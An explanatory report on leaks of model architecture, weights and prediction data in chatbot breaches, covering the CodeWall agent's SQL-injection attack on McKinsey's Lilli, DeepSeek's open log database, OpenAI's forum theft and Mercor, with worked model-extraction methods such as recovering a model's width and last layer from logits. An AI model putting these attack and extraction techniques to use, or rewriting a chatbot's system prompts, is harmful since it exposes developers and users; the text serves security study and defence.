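# Leaks of Model Architecture, Parameters and Prediction Data in Chatbot Breaches

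## What a chatbot service stores and what counts as model data

A chatbot service is a website or app that passes a user's text to a large language model and returns the model's reply. The model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The service keeps records, and an intruder who gets into its storage can copy them. User data are the records about the people who use the service, including their accounts, chats and uploaded files. Model data are the records about the model itself, meaning its design, the numbers it learned in training, and its predictions for particular inputs.

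A stolen chat exposes the person who wrote it, whereas a stolen model can run on the thief's own computers, outside its developer's control. User data and model data overlap somewhat. One log entry can hold a user's question next to the model's probabilities for each word of the answer, and a model's parameters sometimes retain passages of training text closely enough for someone to recover them, which researchers call memorisation.

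### The parts of a service

The main thing a chatbot service stores is its model, which is a folder of files. Anyone can look at the folders for models published by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The folder for DeepSeek-V4-Pro has five small files, the largest 13.1 kB, followed by dozens of 13.9 GB each. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a typical folder contains a configuration file, files for the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), sometimes custom code, and the weights, which are the learned numbers. Developers who keep their models private presumably store much the same files on their own servers.

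An intruder can copy a configuration file in an instant, but taking the weights of a very large model requires moving hundreds of gigabytes out of the network, which defenders are more likely to notice.

A chatbot service runs its model within a fairly ordinary web application with a database. In February 2026, for example, an automated tool from the security company CodeWall got into the production database of Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and records of 728,000 files. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which are standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text to set the chatbot's role and what it should refuse. CodeWall also reported 95 model configurations across 12 types of model, with details of fine-tuned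 versions.

The stored data also included 3.68 million chunks of McKinsey's documents, used for retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it, software fetches documents or web pages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. To find relevant passages, a service usually searches a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

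It is less clear where the underlying files were stored. CodeWall wrote that the filenames amounted to direct download addresses. According to ig.technology, McKinsey replied that it stored the files separately and that they were never at risk. Databases commonly hold only a file's name and address, while the file itself is kept in an object store, a bulk storage service with its own access controls. The number of file records in a breached database therefore doesn't show how many files were stolen.

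CodeWall's inventory includes no weight files. Lilli sent files and messages through outside AI providers, including OpenAI, and a company that uses a provider's model in this way has no copy of it that could leak. NIST notes that different organisations often train a model, deploy it and build applications on it. A break-in at the company whose name is on the chatbot may therefore expose only prompts, settings and logs.

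Companies that train their own models have more to protect. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit, lists two places an intruder may target: model registries, which catalogue model versions, and experiment trackers, which hold the settings and measurements from each training run. Running a model for users also creates files. A model computes intermediate numbers for every piece of text it processes, and DeepSeek (2026) describes saving these to disk so that the server can reuse them when a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one.

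### From text to probabilities

Before a language model predicts the next word, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 entries for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released.

The network then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, 36 in this model. Each token has a vector, an ordered list of numbers that every layer updates based on the other tokens. The vector's length is the hidden dimension, h, which is 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the text encodes information about the next token. A final multiplication turns this vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into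 probabilities. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole process in one line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, a sequence of tokens. The function g is everything the network does before the last layer, and its output g(p) is a vector of h numbers. W is a matrix of learned numbers with h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(p) gives the l logits. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the values are positive and add up to 1. The output f(p) is a probability for every token that could come next.

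If a model's vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software usually stores the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is lower than its logit by the same amount, so anyone who has the log-probabilities also has the logits, apart from one constant added to all of them.

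The last multiplication in gpt-oss-120b computes 201,088 logits from only 2,880 numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of redundancy to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public interface alone.

### Architecture, parameters and adapters

The architecture is the design of the network, which covers its type, the number of layers, the width h, the vocabulary size, and whether it uses experts. Experts are parallel sub-networks inside a layer, only a few of which process any one token. Each expert layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four per token. Hyperparameters are all the values that developers choose instead of leaving them to training. They include the architecture's numbers and settings for the training run, such as how far to adjust the model at each step.

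Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. gpt-oss-120b has 116.83 billion parameters, and its files take up 60.8 GiB because OpenAI compresses most of the parameters to about four bits each. The matrix W has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or about 579 million, which is half a percent of the model's parameters.

A configuration file is where the architecture gets written down. The fields for DeepSeek-V4 appear in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*, a piece of NVIDIA's software for working with models, where the default values match V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions. *DeepSeek V4*, a set of notes on both, has the values for V4-Pro. A selection:

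| Field | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vocab_size` | 129,280 | 129,280 | tokens in the vocabulary |
| `hidden_size` | 4,096 | 7,168 | the width h |
| `num_hidden_layers` | 43 | 61 | layers |
| `n_routed_experts` | 256 | 384 | experts to choose from in a layer |
| `num_experts_per_tok` | 6 | 6 | experts chosen for each token |
| `max_position_embeddings` | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | longest input, in tokens |

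A file of this kind reveals a lot about a model, but not its full design. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* notes that a configuration does not fully define a model's computation, and that the labels on the numbers in a weight file are only conventions until some code interprets them. For example, DeepSeek's configuration has a field `topk_method` with the value `noaux_tc`, which is meaningless without the program that implements it. That program is public for a standard design, but for an unusual private one, a thief would also want the source code.

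Many organisations fine-tune a general model by training it further on their own material. They can change all of its parameters, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour. An adapter does not work without the model it was trained for. But if that model is public, the adapter is the only secret part of the system, and it is a much smaller file to steal than the full model.

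### Prediction data

"Training prediction data" has no settled meaning. It could refer to the text a model trained on, the predictions it made during training, or the predictions of another model that it learned to imitate. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* category includes all of these and more, covering models, datasets and "other telemetry data produced when interacting with a model". Here the phrase means only stored records of what a model output for given inputs. These include losses and answers from training and evaluation, scores from graders and reward models, outputs that developers collect to train another model, and probabilities that a service logs while answering users.

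Training produces a loss for each token, which is the log-probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, with the minus sign removed. In the toy example, the loss is 0.41 if the first token was right and 2.41 if the third was. Developers track the average loss over a training run. The loss for a single document is more sensitive because, according to NIST, attackers can use it to judge whether the document was in the training set, which is known as membership inference. Evaluation adds test questions, the model's answers and their scores to the stored data.

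Developers generate scores when they train a model on the quality of whole answers. NIST gives the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared answers, and the developers trained a separate reward model to predict those preferences. They then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. DeepSeek used reward models with success criteria for particular fields, such as mathematics and coding. Each scored answer produces a record of the prompt, the reply and the score, and enough of these records give a fair idea of what the developer was rewarding.

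Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for its chosen fields, then trained a single model to match them all. It used reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so the process needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Teacher outputs often include reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. These can be long. OpenAI found that its smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a school mathematics competition. The gpt-oss format puts the trace in a separate channel from the answer meant for users. Providers of closed models usually hide the trace from users, but it can still be stored in a log.

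Finally, serving logs can contain log-probabilities. Some public interfaces return these for the few most likely tokens when developers request them, and a service can keep the same numbers for its own monitoring. Storing values for the whole vocabulary would take far more space. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's and two bytes per value, one generated token would take up 0.4 MB and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 400 MB. A leaked log is therefore more likely to contain only the top few values, which limits what an attacker could do with it.

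### Breach and extraction

A breach involves reading files or databases that the service has stored, while extraction involves querying the model through its normal interface and inferring confidential information from the outputs. MITRE has a separate entry for each. *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers the theft of private information by querying, and the other entry, which PromptRiskDB reprints as *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, covers theft by "traditional cyber means", such as an ordinary break-in.

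*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines extraction as an attack in which someone queries the target model, up to some budget, and trains a surrogate model on the resulting input-output pairs to match the target's outputs as closely as possible. This is distillation without permission, and it produces an imitation. NIST cites a proof that exact extraction is impossible, and Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models with billions of them. A copied parameter file, by contrast, is exact. Extraction research is useful for judging breaches because anything a patient customer could have inferred from the public interface was already exposed before the breach.

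One route can also help the other. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat data and models as linked assets, where a weakness in either can expose the other. The "Proof Pudding" case, which appears in OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* (2025), is a real instance: data that leaked from an email filter helped attackers copy its model and get past it. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.)

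Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. One with white-box access has the parameters and can observe every step of the computation. NIST defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and uses "gray-box" for the range between black-box and white-box. A thief who has only the configuration file is a gray-box attacker, because they know the architecture but not the parameters.

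The table groups the stored items by the person or thing they describe. System prompts are hard to classify because they are the operator's instructions, not part of the trained model, but they reveal how the model is set up to behave.

| Stored item | Usual place | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and uploaded files | application database, object store | User data |
| Chat logs | application database | Both, though mainly user data |
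| System prompts | application database or settings files | Model data, loosely |
| Document store | vector database | User data if users supplied the documents, otherwise the operator's own |
| Configuration and model code | model folder or registry | Model data |
| Weights and adapters | model folder or registry | Model data, or both if users' chats went into training |
| Losses, test answers, grader scores | experiment tracker | Model data |
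| Teacher outputs and reasoning traces | training datasets | Model data, or both if the prompts came from users |
| Probabilities from live chats | serving logs | Both |
| Saved intermediate numbers | server disk | Both |

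## Breaches that exposed model data

The fullest public account of a breach that reached model data concerns Lilli, McKinsey's internal chatbot. Three other incidents are also relevant: a 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum, a DeepSeek database found open to the internet in January 2025, and a March 2026 breach of Mercor, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

### How CodeWall got into Lilli

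McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, says more than 70% of McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees use it and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall's AI agent attacked the service with no login and no inside knowledge. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack took two hours and $20 worth of tokens.

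The agent started from technical documentation that McKinsey had left public. It described more than 200 endpoints, addresses where a program accepts requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's developers had protected the content of each search, but not the field names sent with it, against SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's text run as part of a command in SQL, the language databases use. After fifteen attempts the agent was reading live records. It then used a second flaw, a missing check on who may see which record, to read individual employees' search histories.

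SQL injection is one of the oldest flaws in web software. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed this one for more than two years, and that CodeWall had tried a widely used open-source scanner, which also missed it. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds this believable because most testing tools check the values in a request but not the field names.

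### What the agent found there

Besides the chats, accounts and file records, CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces, which together show how the firm organises its use of AI. It also found traces of 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passing through outside AI services, including more than 266,000 vector stores (searchable document collections) at OpenAI.

The exposed model data were the 95 configurations across 12 types of model. According to CodeWall, these showed how McKinsey had instructed the AI to behave, what guardrails it had set, and which models it ran, including fine-tuned models and details of their deployment. It is unclear whether the agent reached all 95 through the database flaw. CodeWall lists them among the things it found after moving "beyond the database", but later says the system prompts were in the same database as everything else. A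 security director quoted by The Stack refers to "95 writable system prompts", which goes further than CodeWall's wording.

CodeWall mentions no layer counts or widths, which fits Lilli's reliance on outside providers' models. Providers usually keep the weights of fine-tuned versions too, so an intruder who saw a list of Lilli's fine-tuned models would learn that they exist and perhaps what they are for, but would not get a working copy.

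Some of the model stack was already public before the breach. In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack that Lilli used OpenAI models to index the firm's documents, GPT-4o to write descriptions of them, and a Cohere ranking model to sort search results, followed by McKinsey's own relevance check. The breach also revealed the exact prompts, the guardrails, the fine-tuned models and the deployment details. The prompts were probably the most useful to an attacker, since Wright had not discussed them.

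The agent could also write to the database, so an intruder with the same access could have rewritten Lilli's instructions. According to CodeWall, Lilli might then have given slightly wrong financial advice, slipped confidential information into answers that consultants pass on, or stopped refusing any request. CodeWall does not report having changed a prompt. It claims that such a change "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some organisations record every database change and keep old versions of their settings.

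### McKinsey's reply and the missing proof

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints on March 2, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published on March 9. Two days later, in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and wrote that it had fixed it within hours. It also wrote that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

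That reply covers only client data. McKinsey did not say whether CodeWall had seen employee accounts, system prompts, model configurations or chats about internal matters. The Financial Times attributed the further assurance that the files themselves were "never at risk" to an unnamed person close to McKinsey. The official statement does not cover how the firm stores its files.

CodeWall published no proof. Kiledjian points out that its post has no screenshots, samples of the commands it used or hashes (digital fingerprints that would let McKinsey or anyone else match a file to CodeWall's copy). His main complaint is that the post doesn't distinguish between the data the agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it took. A database can report how many rows a table has without displaying any of them, so a count of 46.5 million chats doesn't show that anyone read them all. CodeWall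 wrote that it had kept its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and judge its scope, which is consistent with it having counted far more than it read. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour timeline, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow.

The count of 46.5 million chat messages can be checked roughly against McKinsey's usage. At 500,000 prompts a month, three full years would produce 18 million prompts, or 36 million messages counting one reply to each. Heavier recent use or automated messages in the same table could easily explain the difference, so the figure is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with a table that holds only what employees typed.

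Other evidence favours CodeWall. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers, and its statement doesn't challenge them. Michael D'Angelo, who co-founded the AI security company Promptfoo, accepts CodeWall's general account of the attack, partly because researchers have documented similar flaws in other software. But he notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak* that the public record does not independently prove every row count or step. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* adds no independent evidence, since the only report filed under it is CodeWall's own post.

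The vulnerability is well established because McKinsey admitted it. The counts of 95 configurations and 12 model types are plausible, but their only source is CodeWall, which had a product to promote.

McKinsey has a public policy inviting researchers to report flaws, and Price says that following it "counts as explicit authorization". Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not automatically allow someone to list the contents of a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

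### Why one flaw exposed everything

Keeping prompts in a database lets staff edit them without releasing new code, and a service with hundreds of thousands of assistants could hardly store each one's instructions any other way. The application usually logs in to the database under a single account that can read and change whatever the chatbot needs, including users, chats, prompts and settings. If an intruder gets a command past the application, the database runs it with the same permissions as the application's own commands. A flaw in the code that saves searches can therefore let an intruder read or change any table that the account can.

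D'Angelo argues that Lilli's being an AI system mattered here. The method of entry was ordinary, but the same backend seems to have held prompts, routing rules (which decide which model or tool handles a request), search settings and user history. An intruder could therefore change the chatbot's behaviour by editing a database row, without having to trick the model.

Storing secrets separately limits the damage from a breach, as long as no copies are left exposed. If the person close to McKinsey is right, CodeWall got the names of uploaded files but not their contents because the files were stored elsewhere. But CodeWall also found readable passages of the McKinsey research that Lilli searched. A copy made for search can undo much of the benefit of locking up the original. Similarly, moving prompts into a locked settings file would do little good if the application also writes the full prompt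 into each chat record.

Logging collects secrets in one place in much the same way. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses Lilli alongside another exposure, an ordinary misconfiguration that had larger effects because the operator recorded every interaction for training or quality control. DeepSeek's open database shows this in more detail because it held almost nothing but logs.

### DeepSeek's open log database

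In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that required no password. One table held over a million log entries dating from January 6, each with its time, the internal service that produced it, and its text. The logged text included users' chats, secret keys that let programs log in to DeepSeek's services, directory structures and what Wiz called "chatbot metadata".

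Different parts of a service write to a log like this, each recording whatever its programmers thought useful for finding faults. A chat and an access key may therefore end up a few rows apart, although DeepSeek presumably would not have chosen to store them together.

Wiz did not say what the chatbot metadata were. They might have been model names and settings, or only request numbers and timings, so the evidence that model data leaked is weak. Such a leak would hardly have mattered for DeepSeek's main model at the time, DeepSeek-R1. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as open-source, and anyone could already download its weights. The keys were a bigger danger, since a working key can give access to other systems. Wiz also warned that an intruder might have been able to read files on the server, depending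 on how DeepSeek had set up the database.

Wiz wrote that it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, although it clearly saw enough of the log entries to describe them. DeepSeek secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz and did not respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*. Neither company has said whether anyone else found the database first, but anyone who did could have taken a million log entries without having to break in.

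### Design details from OpenAI's staff forum

Unlike DeepSeek, whose researchers had published their model, OpenAI had a design to protect. Early in 2023, someone got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. This account comes from a New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its models.

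OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

The incident became public more than a year later, in July 2024. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", which effectively confirms that something happened. Nobody has said how the intruder got in, which models the posts concerned or how detailed they were. Engineers discussing a model might mention its size, its number of layers or a training trick that worked,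 and a few such remarks could be more useful to a competitor than a configuration file without its code. The remarks could also have been vague or soon out of date.

Some employees worried that a foreign government could do the same. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information, but he said the firing was politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

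OpenAI's executives did not disclose the theft because it exposed model data but did not affect customers. If other developers reason the same way, the public record will contain many leaked chats and few leaked designs, regardless of what intruders take. This theft might never have become public if two people had not been willing to talk to a reporter.

### Mercor and the labs' training methods

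Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and judge material for training AI models. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A supplier like this needs to know what a client wants its model to learn and how to recognise a good answer, but it doesn't need a copy of the model.

The intruders got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had stolen a LiteLLM maintainer's login details and used them to publish versions of the library containing malware that collected passwords and access keys from the computers it ran on. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

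The group probably published the compromised versions before March 27, 2026, the date given in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes an entry about them dated March 25, and Mercor told its contractors in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malware had given the intruder access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30. Mercor also confirmed in the notice that the intruder had downloaded data, so this case, unlike Lilli, involves an acknowledged theft.

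The amount of data stolen is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken about four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. According to a lawsuit, the breach affected more than 40,000 people. Mercor has said that it affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts.

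The Mercor breach may have exposed how AI companies select their training data, their instructions for labelling it and their training strategies, according to The Next Web, which relayed reporting by Wired. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) treated similar claims about clients' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. The samples that Lapsus$ posted appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The three items in The Next Web's list already add up to more than four terabytes, which leaves no separate entry for clients' training material. That material could still be in the source code, messages or tickets, since labelling instructions take up very little space.

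Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor later said the breach had a limited effect on customers' data because many customers work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's. This argument is reasonable, and clients could check it, since Mercor said it had given each of them the findings relevant to them. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, while Meta paused its work with Mercor and then ended it, citing its security review. Meta's decision suggests that it took the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence that Meta's methods leaked, because a company might drop a supplier after any serious breach.

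Labelling instructions set the standard by which people score a model's answers, but they are not architecture, parameters or predictions. The scored answers would be prediction data in the strict sense, but no one has confirmed that the thieves got them.

Attackers targeted users through LiteLLM again in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the project accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key, then removed the file without cancelling the key. An attacker later used the key to spread another password-stealing version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. Within hours of publishing that version, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could use. Such a login gives black-box access to a model at the account owner's expense,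 but does not provide a copy of the model.

### The incidents compared

The table shows which of the four kinds of data each incident exposed. Chat logs that would normally contain the model's replies count as both prediction data and user data.

| Incident | User data | Architecture | Parameters | Prediction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | None, according to the company's executives | Design details from staff discussions, extent unknown | None: the intruder did not reach the systems that hold them | None reported |
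| DeepSeek log database, January 2025 | Chats in over a million log entries | "Chatbot metadata", contents unknown | None reported, and R1's were already public | Probably replies in chats; no probabilities reported |
| McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026 | 46.5 million chats and 57,000 accounts within reach, by CodeWall's count | 95 prompt and model configurations; no internal dimensions reported | None reported | Probably replies in chats; no probabilities reported |
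| Mercor, March 2026 | Contractors' personal data, which the intruder downloaded | None confirmed | None reported | Labelling instructions and perhaps scored answers, unconfirmed |

No breach in the table has entries in all four columns, and none has an entry for parameters, though the reasons differ. McKinsey used other companies' models and probably had no weights to lose. OpenAI kept its weights in systems that the forum intruder did not enter. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights. Mercor supplied training material for models that its clients kept. Whole weight files have leaked on other occasions, but that requires access to the place where a developer stores them, which is rarely a chatbot's database.

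The four incidents also exposed little prediction data. Chat replies are predictions of a kind, but any user could have obtained similar ones by asking the chatbot. Nobody reported leaks of losses, reward scores, hidden reasoning traces or log-probabilities. Developers keep most of those in training systems, which none of these intruders is known to have entered. Log-probabilities are the most likely exception because they can be stored in the same logs as the chats, as DeepSeek's access keys were.

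To get all four kinds of data, an intruder would have to break into the user database, model registry and training records of a company that both trains its own model and serves it to the public. A single stolen administrator login might give access to all three, and the malware that reached Mercor was built to collect logins.

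## What recorded predictions reveal about a model

The breaches described above exposed little prediction data, but experiments show what a thief could do with more of it. Researchers who study extraction start from a list of inputs with the model's output for each, which is also what a log contains. A thief who copies a log gets that list without having to build it one request at a time, as a customer must.

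### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that let customers train small prediction models and, in some cases, sell access to them. A common type was logistic regression, a formula for yes-or-no predictions such as whether an email is spam. With two input features, x₁ and x₂, the formula is

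p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Here p is the predicted probability of "yes", w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and b is a learned constant called the bias. The sum in brackets is known as the log-odds, and anyone who has p can get it back by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). Each record of an input and its probability therefore gives one equation for the unknown numbers. Suppose a leaked log contains three records:

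| Input (x₁, x₂) | Recorded probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | b + w₁ = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b + w₂ = −0.5 |

The model's only parameters are a bias of 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1. For the input (1, 1), which is not in the log, the copy and the original both give log-odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.8176.

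A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 records are enough to copy it if none of the inputs is redundant. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one in a billion. On Amazon's service, they copied a model they had trained in their own account with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost much less than building it.

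This method uses inputs picked at random in advance, so other people's inputs from a stolen log could also work. But real inputs are less varied than random ones. If every record in the log has the same value for some feature, the thief can't separate that feature's weight from the bias, and the copy will only be reliable for similar inputs. Decision trees, another type of model, are harder to copy from a log because Tramèr and colleagues had to choose each new query based on earlier answers, which a thief with a fixed set of records cannot do.

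The equations are harder to solve for neural networks, but the approach still works on small ones. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17% of test cases, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Returning only the predicted category, without probabilities, is a partial defence. Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that agreed on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. If a company hides probabilities from its customers but keeps them in its logs, anyone who steals the logs gets the data that makes copying easier.

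Nobody has scaled complete extraction up to a chatbot. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes recovering parameters from predicted categories alone, in tests on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) claims the first guarantees for recovering the parameters of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. Its results extend to a single-layer model, whereas gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers. Carlini and colleagues point out that many earlier methods also rely on changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes, which does not work when the input is a sequence of whole tokens.

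### The rank of a language model's outputs

The final step of a language model, the multiplication by W, is much simpler than the rest. Imagine a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and a log with the logits from three prompts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prompt C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

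Row C is twice row A plus three times row B, so only two of the rows are independent and the table has a rank of 2. Three unrelated rows of four numbers would almost certainly have a rank of 3. More prompts would not raise the rank, because the model computes every row by multiplying W by a vector of only two numbers. The thief learns the model's width by counting the independent rows.

Logs are more likely to contain log-probabilities than logits, and the two differ by an unknown constant in each row. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the pattern survives subtracting each row's average. Row A becomes (0, −1, 0, 1), row B becomes (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25) and row C becomes (−0.75, 0.25, 2.25, −1.75). Row C is still twice row A plus three times row B.

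Computers round their numbers, so in practice no row is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found about 2,048 strong patterns, after which the strengths dropped sharply to the level of rounding noise. The drop did not appear with fewer than 2,048 prompts.

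The same calculation recovers W itself, with one ambiguity. In the toy example, the thief can use rows A and B as the two columns of W, which gives prompt C the internal vector (2, 3). But a matrix with the columns (1, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1) produces the same log if prompt C's vector is (2, 1) and prompt A's is (1, −1). No amount of logged output could show which matrix is the real one. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover W only up to multiplication by some h × h matrix. To check their results, they found the h × h matrix that best aligned their version with the true W and measured the error that remained:

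| Model | True width | Recovered width | Average error in W | Query cost for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 | open model |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 | open model |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 | open model |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 | open model |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 | open model |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 | open model |
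| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.0007 | $12 |

For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02. The result for GPT-2 Small, the one clear miss, is arguably correct because that model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

OpenAI had given permission for the tests on its models and confirmed the widths. Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish these. They did not extract the two models' last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. Finlayson and colleagues, who had discovered the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width and put the cost of finding it at under $1,000.

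### What stays hidden

The last layer is only a small part of a model, and a thief cannot run it without the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The model's width is more informative because wider models usually have more parameters overall. The result was alarming mainly because nobody had previously extracted any exact parameters from a deployed language model.

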